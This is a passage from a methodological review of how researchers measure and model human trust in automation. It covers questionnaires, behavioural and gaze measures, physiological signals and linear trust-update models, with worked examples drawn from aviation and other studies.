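A reliability of 0.80 also depends on the group of people measured. If the researcher recruits pilots who are more alike, so that the standard deviation falls to 10 and the variance to 100, the noise variance is still 80 and the reliability drops to 0.20, even though the question is the same. For studies of change, reporting the noise in points is more useful.

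### Tracking trust as it changes

Longer questionnaires give less noisy scores but take more time to answer. The table is based on three assumptions: each item takes five seconds, items correlate at 0.5 with each other, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 on a 100-point scale.

| Items | Time to answer | Reliability | Change needed to exceed 95% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 0.50 | 39 points |
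| 3 | 15 seconds | 0.75 | 28 points |
| 12 | 1 minute | 0.92 | 15 points |
| 40 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 0.98 | 9 points |

The figures make the long questionnaires look better than they are, because a passing mood can affect all the answers in one sitting, and averaging them won't remove its effect. The questionnaires also take too long to complete during some tasks. An aircraft descending at 500 feet per minute covers its last 1,000 feet in two minutes, so a pilot who started the 40-item questionnaire at 1,000 feet would not finish it before touchdown.

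In a simulator, the researcher can pause the landing while the participant answers, but Kohn and colleagues warn that interruptions can change the task and make people perform worse. Asking afterwards relies on the participant's memory and gives a single score for the whole flight, even though trust may have changed several times.

A single question asked repeatedly avoids this. If the pilot reconsiders her rating each time instead of repeating the last one, twelve answers spread over a minute could contain about as much information as one 12-item questionnaire, and would also show when her trust changed. Kohn and colleagues note that a single question has measured mental workload as accurately as much longer questionnaires. They call for research on whether this works for trust, and meanwhile recommend taking the question from a validated questionnaire. Razin and Feigh prefer at least three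 items, because single ratings vary a lot when people repeat them.

"Up, same, down" buttons interrupt even less, but they don't record the size of a change. Suppose five smooth landings each raise a pilot's trust by 0.02 and one failure lowers it by 0.20. She presses "up" five times and "down" once, which looks like a gain, but her trust has fallen by 0.10. The buttons can also miss slow changes, because she may press "same" every time if each step is too small to notice. They are best for recording when trust changes, with an occasional full rating to measure its level.

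A sensible plan for most studies of how trust changes is to give a validated questionnaire before and after the session and ask a single question at fixed points during it. Asking the single question alongside the questionnaire at the start and end shows whether the two agree. Researchers can also ask participants for their trust threshold, the level of confidence they need before they trust the system. Eurocontrol's work on its questionnaire found that operators saw trusting a system as a yes-or-no decision that required such a level, and that most could say what it was.

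Repeated questions may change the trust they are supposed to measure. A pilot who has to say every thirty seconds whether she trusts the autopilot may start to wonder what is wrong with it. To check, the researcher can have some pilots fly the same session and answer only at the end. If their final ratings are higher on average than those of the pilots who were asked throughout, the repeated questions probably lowered trust.

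## Measuring trust through behaviour and bodily signals

Researchers can study a pilot's trust without interrupting her with questions. The flight computer logs every press of the disengage switch, and sensors can track her eyes, heart, skin and brain throughout a landing. These methods give continuous data, and a pilot who wants to please the researcher can't change her heart rate as easily as she can change a rating. But none of them measures trust directly, so researchers have to show how closely each measure tracks it.

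### What people do with a system

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) and *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) discuss the behaviours in the table as measures of trust or dependence. The last column gives some reasons other than trust for these behaviours.

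| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the system on, or leaving it on | High trust | She is too busy to do the job by hand |
| Switching it off | Low trust | The situation is riskier, or she wants the practice |
| Agreeing with its advice | High trust | She had reached the same answer herself |
| Responding slowly to its alerts | Low trust | She was doing something else |
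| Checking its work, such as opening the raw data | Low trust | Her procedures require it |
| Looking at it often | Low trust | She has time to spare |

Agreement with an automated aid is easy to quantify. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compliance is the percentage of the aid's "target present" verdicts that a screener confirms, and reliance is the percentage of its "target absent" verdicts that she accepts. If the aid flags 40 bags and she confirms 30 of those verdicts, her compliance is 75%.

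But a screener can score highly without trusting the aid. Suppose she never looks at it, and she and the aid each judge 90% of bags correctly, with unrelated errors. They are both right on 81% of bags and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, avoided this problem by asking people for an answer before showing them the aid's, then measuring how often they switched when the two disagreed. This works for decision aids, but not for tasks that can be done only once, such as landing a plane.

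The type of error an aid makes can also affect compliance and reliance in opposite ways. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss threats or to raise false alarms. The experimenters made both kinds of error equally noticeable, and both lowered rated trust by similar amounts. Yet people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms.

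That is sensible behaviour. Suppose 20 flights in every 100 involve a real threat, and two aids each make 8 mistakes. The miss-prone aid overlooks 8 threats but never raises a false alarm, while the alarm-prone aid catches all 20 but also sounds on 8 safe flights. The miss-prone aid's alerts are always correct, but 8 of its 88 silences are wrong. The alarm-prone aid's silences are always correct, but 8 of its 28 alerts are wrong. A person who trusted the two aids equally would still have good reason to treat their alerts and silences differently. A researcher who used compliance to measure trust would conclude that people trusted the miss-prone aid more, and one who used reliance would conclude the opposite.

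### How closely dependence follows rated trust

Patton reviewed studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence through behaviour. Across 14 articles, the average correlation between the two was 0.15, with individual results from −0.23 to 0.71. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how much people depend on automation. At that correlation, knowing how often a pilot used an autopilot would reduce the typical error in predicting her trust rating by only about 1%.

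The exact average correlation is uncertain. Patton's discussion gives 0.13, but the results table lists 25 correlations from only 10 articles, with a simple average of 0.145 and an average of 0.165 when weighted by the number of people. One article, by Chien's group, accounts for about half of that weight, and excluding it lowers the weighted average to 0.10. All of these averages are small, so the conclusion is the same whichever is right.

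Small samples could explain the wide range. The correlation of 0.71 comes from six people and has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.97. The correlation of −0.23 comes from 18 people and has an interval from about −0.63 to 0.27. Either study could have produced its result by chance even if the true correlation were 0.15.

Patton and Wickens (2024) describe the correlation as "quite low" in the abstract of the journal version, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, but give no figure there. They add that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. A researcher who inferred trust from use alone would therefore tend to underestimate how much trust in an improved autopilot had grown.

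There are several reasons to think that 0.15 understates the relationship. One is measurement noise, which weakens correlations. If the trust scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the dependence scores 0.7, the corrected correlation is

0.15 / √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.20

That raises the explained variance to 4%. For noise to hide a true correlation of 0.5, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.3, lower than most researchers would accept. It is fair to account for noise, but doing so doesn't make dependence a good measure of trust.

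Some of the 25 correlations also come from the same people, for example one for compliance and another for reliance. This doesn't necessarily bias the average, but it means there is less independent evidence than the number of correlations suggests. Selective reporting probably raises the average. Patton notes that one article reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation between trust and compliance.

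The best objection is that Patton's correlations compare different people, while someone forecasting a pilot's trust cares about changes in that pilot. Suppose one pilot rates her trust at 0.8 but uses the autopilot on only 60% of landings, because her airline wants her to practise. Another rates his trust at 0.5 but uses the autopilot on 80% of landings, because his radio is always busy. Across the two pilots, higher trust goes with less use. But if each pilot used the autopilot on another 10% of landings whenever their trust rose by 0.1, changes in use would track changes in trust perfectly.

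Studies that follow people over time give this idea limited support. Holland and colleagues had 80 people judge, with the help of an aid, whether images contained more blue or orange squares. For half, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of trials, and for the rest it fell from 100% to 50%. People's willingness to switch to the aid's answer followed its accuracy, but their trust ratings, given every ten trials, stayed flat.

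People's dependence on the aid seems to have changed while their trust did not, though part of the change may come from how dependence was measured. An aid that is always right contradicts people only when they are wrong, and they are probably unsure on those trials. An aid that guesses also contradicts them when they are right and more confident. So people might switch to the better aid's answer more often even if they trusted it no more than the other.

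Reliance and trust can also recover differently after errors. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, once an AI system's errors stopped, people reported relying on it as much as before, but their rated trust did not recover.

Ranes and colleagues tested 17 US Army aviators on a simulator with four simultaneous tasks, each of which they could hand over to automation. The aviators filled in the Jian questionnaire after each of four trials. Neither these trust ratings nor their general propensity to trust technology predicted how long they left the automation on. Their use of automation depended far more on the task. Out of 68 opportunities for each task, the aviators chose unprompted to automate resource management 59 times and target tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. When the software suggested switching automation on, they were more likely to agree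 if their workload was high.

With only 17 people, a correlation across people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so this result can't rule out a weak link. It does suggest that the task predicts an aviator's use of automation better than the aviator's trust does.

Other studies have found stronger links. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 between trust and compliance in two groups totalling 42 people. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8% of the variance in how far dermatologists moved towards an AI system's advice, equivalent to a correlation of 0.24. (The article gives 24.1% for a narrower measure of reliance, but the test statistic beside that figure implies about 6%.)

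The relationship between trust and use evidently varies with the task, the measure and the people, so researchers can't apply a correlation from another study to estimate trust from use. Those who want to substitute behaviour for trust ratings need to collect both, at least until the relationship for that task is clear.

### Gaze and monitoring

People who distrust a machine have a reason to watch it. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and eye movements towards automation, meaning that people who trusted it more tended to look at it less. That correlation would explain almost 10% of the variance, compared with 2% for dependence. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

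The evidence for the average correlation of −0.31 is limited, since it comes from three correlations in two studies, one with 35 people and one with six. Patton left out another study, with a correlation of +0.35, because its participants had to click to see more information, which takes more effort than a glance. The distinction is reasonable, but including the study would have weakened the average to −0.14.

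Later work supports the link but does not settle how strong it is. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked at automation less often when they trusted its performance more. Trust in its process or purpose had no such relationship. For example, someone might believe that an autopilot's designers meant well and still want to watch it in a crosswind.

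In a driving experiment, *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) found that drivers' trust ratings were strongly related to monitoring but only weakly to how quickly they took over. It describes earlier findings on trust and behaviour as similarly mixed.

Workload is a serious problem for gaze measures because a busy person has less time to look at anything. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky's group in which higher workload made people look at an automated task less, while their rated trust in it fell. A researcher with only the eye-tracking data would have concluded that trust had risen. In an experiment by Zhang and Yang, people also looked at the automated task less under a heavier workload, but their rated trust didn't change.

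Gaze may also return to normal sooner than trust does. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people use an automated car in a driving simulator and let them watch videos while it drove. For one group, the car swerved badly into the next lane twice early in the drive. These drivers' trust fell at once and then recovered over several ratings. They also watched the road more after the swerves, but this extra monitoring faded about as quickly as it had appeared. Ebinger and colleagues couldn't tell whether trust and gaze recover at different speeds or whether their measurements produced the difference.

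A gaze measure is therefore most useful when workload and display layout stay the same. Even then, a researcher needs to know how much each pilot normally looks at the autopilot, because some pilots check everything.

### Why takeovers alone cannot measure trust

Suppose a pilot takes over when her trust falls below her trust threshold, and that small unpredictable influences, such as a distracting radio call, sometimes tip the decision. A simple model of this is

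P(takeover) = Φ((threshold − trust) / noise)

P(takeover) is the probability that she takes over, and noise is the typical size of the unpredictable influences. Φ, the normal cumulative curve, gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is about 16% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

Suppose a pilot takes over from the autopilot when her trust in it, plus some random noise, falls below a threshold. If her trust is 0.7, her threshold is 0.6 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, she takes over on 16% of landings. If the wind picks up and her threshold rises to 0.8, she takes over on 84% of landings, although her trust in the autopilot hasn't changed.

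A researcher with only the switch log can't tell that this happened, because the user would also have taken control 84% of the time if her threshold had stayed at 0.6 and her trust had fallen to 0.5.

| What happened | Trust | Threshold | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 0.7 | 0.6 | 16% |
| Her threshold rose | 0.7 | 0.8 | 84% |
| Her trust fell | 0.5 | 0.6 | 84% |
| Both rose by 0.2 from the calm day | 0.9 | 0.8 | 16% |

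As the last row shows, adding 0.2 to both trust and threshold doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different values of trust and threshold can predict exactly the same data, however many landings the researcher records.

The size of the noise is also unknown. A gap of 0.2 between the pilot's trust and her threshold, with noise of 0.2, gives the same takeover rate as a gap of 0.1 with noise of 0.1. A researcher can therefore tell from the log whether her trust is above or below the threshold and how large the gap is relative to the noise, but not the size of the gap itself.

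The same problem affects the threshold curves from the Ribbit flights and the results of some controlled experiments. Ebinger and colleagues compared a low-risk drive in sunshine with a high-risk drive in heavy rain and poor visibility. In the high-risk drive, the car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a 1–7 scale, and takeovers per drive rose from 1.32 to 3.32. The share of time drivers spent looking at the videos instead of the road fell from 42% to 27%.

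Swerving can lower drivers' trust in the car, but rain and money can also make them demand more of it. Because all of these changed together, the extra takeovers could have come from higher thresholds, lower trust or both. The falling ratings suggest that lower trust played a part, but they don't show how large it was. Every driver also did the high-risk drive second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this probably worked against their result, since trust usually grows with use. They may be right, but that doesn't show how many of the extra takeovers came from lower trust rather than higher thresholds.

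A researcher can separate them by changing the autopilot's performance and the risk one at a time, and asking for trust ratings in both cases. Suppose the pilot again starts with a rating of 0.7 and takes over on 16% of landings. The researcher makes the autopilot fly less accurately while keeping the weather and the consequences of failure the same. The pilot's rating falls to 0.6, and she now takes over on 50% of landings.

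At a 50% takeover rate, her trust equals her threshold, so her threshold is 0.6. The bracket in the formula rose from −1 to 0 as her trust fell by 0.1, so the noise must be 0.1. The researcher then restores the original autopilot and raises only the stakes. Her rating returns to 0.7, but she now takes over on 84% of landings. The bracket is therefore +1, so her new threshold is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

The researcher can then test these values on a combination he hasn't tried. With the worse autopilot and the higher stakes, trust should be 0.6 and the threshold 0.8, so the bracket comes to 2 and the pilot should take over on about 98% of landings. If she takes over on only 60%, something in the model is wrong.

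The method assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal, that the noise is the same in every condition, and that higher stakes don't lower the pilot's rating of the autopilot. These assumptions might well fail. If her rating falls when only the stakes change, she may be rating risk as well as trust, and the researcher should review the question's wording. Estimating a takeover rate also requires many landings, during which her trust may change. The researcher can reduce this problem by mixing the conditions rather than running them one after another.

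### Brain, skin and heart signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity from one fraction of a second to the next. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity more precisely, but the person has to lie in a scanner. Other sensors measure heart rate, heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies) and skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

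*Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (Hopko and Mehta, 2021) reviews 11 studies that changed people's trust in automation and reported where brain activity changed with it. Most of the studies used EEG and the rest used fMRI, usually while people interacted with algorithms that gave both right and wrong answers. In the EEG studies that varied the automation's reliability, activity near the top and front of the head was stronger when trust was lower.

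Unreliable algorithms make more errors, and the brain responds to errors whether or not they affect trust. Hopko and Mehta acknowledge that the signals may reflect only the effect of reliability. In studies that changed something else, such as the expected return on an investment, the locations varied more. Workload may also cause the signals, since it tends to rise as trust falls, and they recommend controlling for it.

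In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) looked for a brain signal that tracks trust. They recorded EEG from 24 Sandia National Laboratories employees who watched a simulated algorithm identify letters with 60% or 90% accuracy. Participants rated the more accurate algorithm as more trustworthy. One late brain response was also larger for its errors, probably because they were rarer and more surprising.

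But there was little evidence that the brain responses tracked how much each person trusted the algorithm. Stites and colleagues correlated rated trust with three brain responses in each of four conditions, and only one of the 12 correlations was significant, at −0.49. With 24 people, a correlation that strong would occur about 1.6% of the time if there were no real relationship. Across 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is about 18%, so this one could easily be luck.

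Heart and skin signals have a similar weakness. Ranes and colleagues point out that the physiological measures proposed for trust all track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. If a pilot's heart rate rises from 75 to 95 beats per minute during a gusty approach, she may distrust the autopilot, or she may trust it and be worried about the wind or busy on the radio. The 2019 driving experiment found no significant relationship between heart rate variability and rated trust. Stites and colleagues describe another study, of a self-driving golf cart, in which heart measures agreed poorly with both behaviour and ratings. Different timescales may partly explain this, because the researchers measured heart activity over the 20 seconds after an event.

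Heart signals might be more useful for studying the trust threshold. Ranes and colleagues recorded aviators' heart activity and eye movements as possible indicators of perceived risk and workload, and plan to analyse the recordings later. If heart rate rises while trust ratings hold steady, a researcher has some reason to attribute extra takeovers to a higher threshold, but would still have to rule out workload.

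### Recognising trust in new people and new tasks

Some researchers combine several signals in a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories such as high and low trust. Akash's group, whose study is included in Hopko and Mehta's review, built a classifier from EEG and skin response. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied the Ribbit flights, used eye movements in a simulated alarm task to try to recognise whether operators' trust was well calibrated. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Hopko and Mehta's review compares the locations of brain activity but doesn't report how accurately the signals classify trust.

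An accuracy figure would mean little without the share of reports that are high trust. If people report high trust 80% of the time, a program that always answers "high" is 80% accurate without having learned anything. Accuracy can also mislead if researchers label a moment "high trust" because the person complied with the machine. The classifier then learns to recognise compliance, which may have little to do with trust.

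A classifier can also appear to detect trust when it is identifying individual people. Suppose one participant has a resting heart rate of 55 and always reports high trust, while another has a rate of 80 and always reports low trust. If recordings from both appear in the training and test data, the classifier can do well by using heart rate to tell the two participants apart. It would then misjudge a new pilot with a heart rate of 80 who trusts the autopilot. To find out whether a classifier works on new people, researchers need to test it on people who are not in the training data.

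Applying a classifier to a new task is probably harder still. Hopko and Mehta conclude that nobody knows how well brain signals of trust transfer between kinds of automation, because most studies were small, tightly controlled and about decision aids. They note that 90% reliability may be acceptable in a diagnostic aid but not in a vehicle, so the same error could provoke different reactions.

A result from de Visser's group disappeared when Stites and colleagues made small changes to the experiment. In the original, people who trusted an algorithm more had a larger brain response to its errors. Stites and colleagues replaced the arrows in the task with letters and, in some conditions, made the algorithm better at one letter than the other. They found correlations between −0.31 and 0.08 for the same brain response, none of them significant. With 24 people, they could have missed a modest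 relationship. But if a signal may not carry over from arrows to letters, researchers who want to use it in a cockpit will have to validate it there against pilots' ratings.

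## Models that update trust by a linear rule

In 1992 Lee and Moray published one of the first attempts to calculate trust from one moment to the next, using their simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that each volunteer completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. The experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

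Lee's 1992 doctoral thesis on the same kind of plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults on trust spread over several trials. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, reports that when faults were continual, trust took six trials to reach its lowest point, then gradually recovered even though the faults went on.

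### The time-series equation

A simple regression on the current trial can't reproduce delays like these, because it ignores everything that happened earlier. Lee and Moray therefore used a time-series model, in which the past affects the present. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give the equation, which we can write as

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t − 1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t − 1)] + e(t)

T(t) is trust on trial *t*. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F indicates whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. φ₁ is the share of the last trial's trust that carries over, and φ₂ and φ₃ determine how much the last trial's performance and faults still affect trust. e(t) is random noise.

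To illustrate the delay with invented constants, suppose φ₁ is 0.5, A₂ is −2 and φ₃ is 0.8, and a fault occurs on one trial only. On that trial, trust is 2 points lower than it would have been. On the next trial, half of that loss carries over and the earlier fault takes off another 1.6 points, so trust is 2.6 points lower. The loss then halves on each trial, to 1.3 and then 0.65. Trust is lowest on the trial after the fault, even though the pump is working again.

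The equation is worse at explaining the recovery of trust under continual faults. If the fault and the plant's performance both stay constant, the equation predicts that trust moves steadily towards one level and stays there, so it can't fall for six trials and then rise. Something else must have changed, plausibly performance, since volunteers may have learned to keep the juice flowing despite a bad pump.

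Lee's thesis fits a related time-series model, which predicts how much people used the automation rather than how much they trusted it. Using trust, self-confidence and each person's own bias, the model explained from 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used each automatic controller. These high figures measure how well the equation fitted data Lee already had. A later experiment with different faults gave similar results, which is evidence for the form of the model. Using the constants from one experiment to predict the next would be a harder test.

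Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that the model doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that it is hard to apply outside the plant. To use it for an autopilot, for example, an engineer would first have to decide what "output divided by input" means during an approach to a runway. They report that a later model by Guo and Yang, which treats trust as a probability, predicted trust better.

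### Trust compared with self-confidence

A volunteer who distrusts the pump may still leave it on automatic if she thinks she would do worse by hand. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models this comparison between trust in the automation and confidence in manual control. It adapts decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference builds over time until it is strong enough to trigger a choice.

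The model has four steps. First, the operator updates her belief about how capable the automation is, moving part of the way towards what she has just observed. Second, trust moves part of the way towards that belief:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n − 1) + sB(n) + noise

Here B is the belief and *s* is the share of the gap that trust closes at each step. Third, her self-confidence follows her belief about her own manual control in the same way. Fourth, the model subtracts self-confidence from trust. She switches to manual when the difference falls below −θ and back to automatic when it rises above θ. Between those limits she stays in her current mode.

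The last rule makes dependence lag behind trust. For example, an operator's trust is 0.9 and her self-confidence stays at 0.6. The example uses Gao and Lee's values, *s* = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, and ignores noise and any delay in her beliefs. A fault cuts the automation's capability from 0.9 to 0.2.

| Step | Capability | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Automatic |
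| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.38 | −0.23 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.31 | Switches to manual |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.59 | −0.01 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.22 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.26 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.28 | Switches to automatic |

At step 2 she leaves the automation on when her trust is 0.38, and at step 7 she keeps it off when her trust is 0.86. If the model is right, nobody can work out her trust from the switch's position without knowing what she was doing before.

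The table assumes that the operator can watch the automation while it is off, as an air traffic controller can see a radar display without acting on it. A photocopier's automatic sorter, however, shows how well it works only when someone uses it. When the operator can't observe the automation, Gao and Lee have her belief drift back towards its initial value. With the drift rate from their simulations and an initial belief of 0.9, she would need more than 150 steps to switch back, compared with five in the table. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why trust and reliance recovered quickly in some experiments and not in others.

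Gao and Lee tested the model on an earlier experiment in which 24 people ran a version of the pasteurisation plant. Some heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise. Each group experienced faults in automatic and in manual control, in different orders. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators and compared how the simulated and real operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions.

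They had picked the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to these data, so this was another fit to data already seen. They acknowledge this and write that a good fit is not a sufficient test. For example, in the condition with the 79% fit, they also tried setting *s* to 1, so that trust follows belief with no delay, and still got 77%. Removing the delay from belief instead gave 80%. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the delay is in belief or in trust. Removing the threshold, however, cut the fit to 6%, because people nearly always spent a whole trial in one mode and simulated operators without a threshold kept switching.

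The model also tracked average trust well, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.90 across the conditions. But the correlation for self-confidence fell to 0.47 in one condition, largely because one participant's self-confidence collapsed when the fault began. A participant like this is a much bigger problem for predicting individuals than for modeling the average operator.

The other main limitation is that the model needs the true capabilities of the automation and the operator, each as a single number, which Gao and Lee acknowledge would be hard to supply for complex systems. But with those numbers, the model can run before anyone has used the system. In *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass call such models "offline" and recommend them for comparing designs early on. An engineer could use one to estimate whether pilots would return to the autopilot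 sooner if a display showed its planned controls while it was disengaged.

### The general rule, worked by hand

Gao and Lee's trust equation is a special case of a simpler rule that many models share:

T[k + 1] = aT[k] + bP[k] + c

The linear rule is T[k + 1] = *a*T[k] + *b*P[k] + *c*, where *k* numbers the events, such as landings. T[k] is trust before event *k*, P[k] is how well the system performs in it, and T[k + 1] is trust afterwards. *a* is the share of present trust that carries over, *b* is the effect of performance, and *c* is a fixed amount that raises or lowers trust at every event. Gao and Lee's version replaces performance with perceived capability and sets *a* = 1 − s, *b* = s and *c* = 0.

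Let *a* be 0.9, *b* be 0.1 and *c* be 0.05, with a good landing scored as +1 and a failed one as −1. A pilot starts with a trust of 0.70 and sees three good landings, then a failed one.

| Event | Calculation | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 × 0.700 + 0.1 + 0.05 | 0.780 |
| Success | 0.9 × 0.780 + 0.1 + 0.05 | 0.852 |
| Success | 0.9 × 0.852 + 0.1 + 0.05 | 0.917 |
| Failure | 0.9 × 0.917 − 0.1 + 0.05 | 0.775 |

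Each success adds less trust than the one before, and the failure removes slightly more than the previous two successes added. But if the fourth and fifth landings had also been good, trust would have reached 0.975 and then 1.03, which is above the scale's maximum of 1. With constant performance, the rule moves trust towards (bP + c)/(1 − a), which is 0.15/0.1, or 1.5, for an unbroken run of successes.

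One remedy is to score performance from 0 to 1, set *c* to zero and make *a* and *b* add up to 1. Trust is then a weighted average of past performance and can't leave the scale. But this also makes everyone's trust settle around the system's true success rate, so the model can't represent a pilot who overtrusts a mediocre autopilot for years.

A linear rule can also take a person's earlier trust into account. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2017 model by Akash's group in which trust moves toward three values at once: the latest experience, a running average of the person's past trust, and a fixed expectation the person brings to the session. Suppose a pilot's trust is 0.7, her running average is 0.8, her expectation is 0.6, and each value changes her trust by a tenth of the gap between them. After a failure, scored as 0, her trust changes by −0.07 + 0.01 − 0.01 = −0.07. The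 running average slightly reduces the drop for someone with a long history of high trust, but researchers have to estimate how strongly each of the two added values affects trust.

### Do failures count for more?

The rule also has only one value of *b*, so a success and an equally large failure change trust by the same amount in opposite directions. Many researchers think people lose trust faster than they gain it, in which case the rule is wrong.

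Yang and colleagues tested this with 75 people who had to pick out pictures they had seen before. On each of 40 trials, the participant chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and marked their trust in the aid on a line. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Its failures changed trust more than its successes did.

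Part of this result is arithmetic. If a person's trust ends up roughly where it started, the rises and falls must add up to about the same total. An aid that is right 80% of the time has four successes for every failure, so the average fall after a failure has to be about four times as large as the average rise after a success.

A rule with a single *b* can produce this pattern. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1 in the weighted average, a person whose trust has settled at 0.8 gains 0.02 after a success and loses 0.08 after a failure. Failures have more effect here only because trust is near the top of the scale. At a trust of 0.2, a success would have four times the effect of a failure.

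People may well weigh failures more heavily than successes, but a larger average drop in trust isn't enough to show it. A researcher would need to compare successes and failures that start from the same moderate level of trust, or test whether a rule with two values of *b* predicts held-out ratings better than a rule with one.

Yang and colleagues also found effects that the rule misses no matter how many values of *b* it uses. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant had picked the wrong picture without help, and an incorrect one lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong. If P records only whether the aid was right, the rule predicts the same change regardless of the participant's own answer or the final outcome. A modeller could add both as inputs, but the model would then need more parameters.

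### Separate rules for good and bad performance

Williams and colleagues addressed both faults with a switched linear model, published in October 2025. It uses one set of values for *a*, *b* and *c* when performance is good and another when it is bad. When trust is near 0% or 100%, other settings shrink the effect of performance and push trust back towards the middle.

Their 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching a square 50 kilometres wide for 30 survivors. The robots moved in a ring, and the participant set its radius with a slider. A wider ring covered ground faster but detected survivors less reliably, and fuel was limited. Participants could also earn points by doing two-digit subtractions.

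Before each session, participants filled in the 14-item version of Schaefer's trust scale, which set their starting trust level. During the session, they reported whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and each reported change moved the recorded value by 5 percentage points. The simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report. After a one-minute practice, everyone did two full sessions. Williams and colleagues estimated the parameters from the first session and tested the predictions on the second, which was held-out data, unlike in the earlier fits.

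Performance was the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate for the session so far, so it counted as "bad" when the recent rate was less than half the average. The researchers measured the recent rate over a window of 5 to 120 seconds, choosing whichever length fitted best.

They fitted a model to each person and one to everybody together. Then they sorted people into three groups with similar values of *a* and fitted a model to each group. They stopped at three because using more groups left some with only one person. The group sizes in the table are inferred from the percentages in the paper.

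| Model | People | *a* (bad, good) | *b* (bad, good) | *c* (bad, good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | – | 1.00, 1.00 | 13.6, 11.1 | 0.02, 0.03 |
| "Ambivalent", 59.2% | 29 | 0.998, 0.997 | 24.2, 8.9 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| "Pessimistic", 32.6% | 16 | 0.988, 0.997 | −2.7, −4.8 | 0.93, 0.28 |
| "Optimistic", 8.2% | 4 | 0.996, 0.971 | 202, 114 | 0.46, 2.04 |

The group sizes add up to 49, not 51. The published percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, and no division of 51 people gives all three. The paper mentions no exclusions. Perhaps two participants had too few good or bad spells for the researchers to estimate both sets of parameters, but that is a guess.

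The ambivalent group gives the best support for switching. Its *b* is almost three times as large for bad performance as for good, although its two values of *a* are nearly equal. Pooling everyone shrinks the difference in *b* to about a fifth. The reporting method may have hidden some of the difference, because each report of a loss counted as 5 points, however serious the loss.

The pessimistic group has negative values of *b*, so finding survivors faster within a good spell lowers trust, and finding them more slowly within a bad spell raises it. It is hard to believe that a third of people react this way. One possible explanation is that survivors become scarcer as a search goes on, so the rate of finding them falls even if the robots are doing well, while a participant's trust may still be growing because of the survivors already found. Reports that arrive up to 45 seconds late could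 also match a rise in trust to the wrong stretch of performance.

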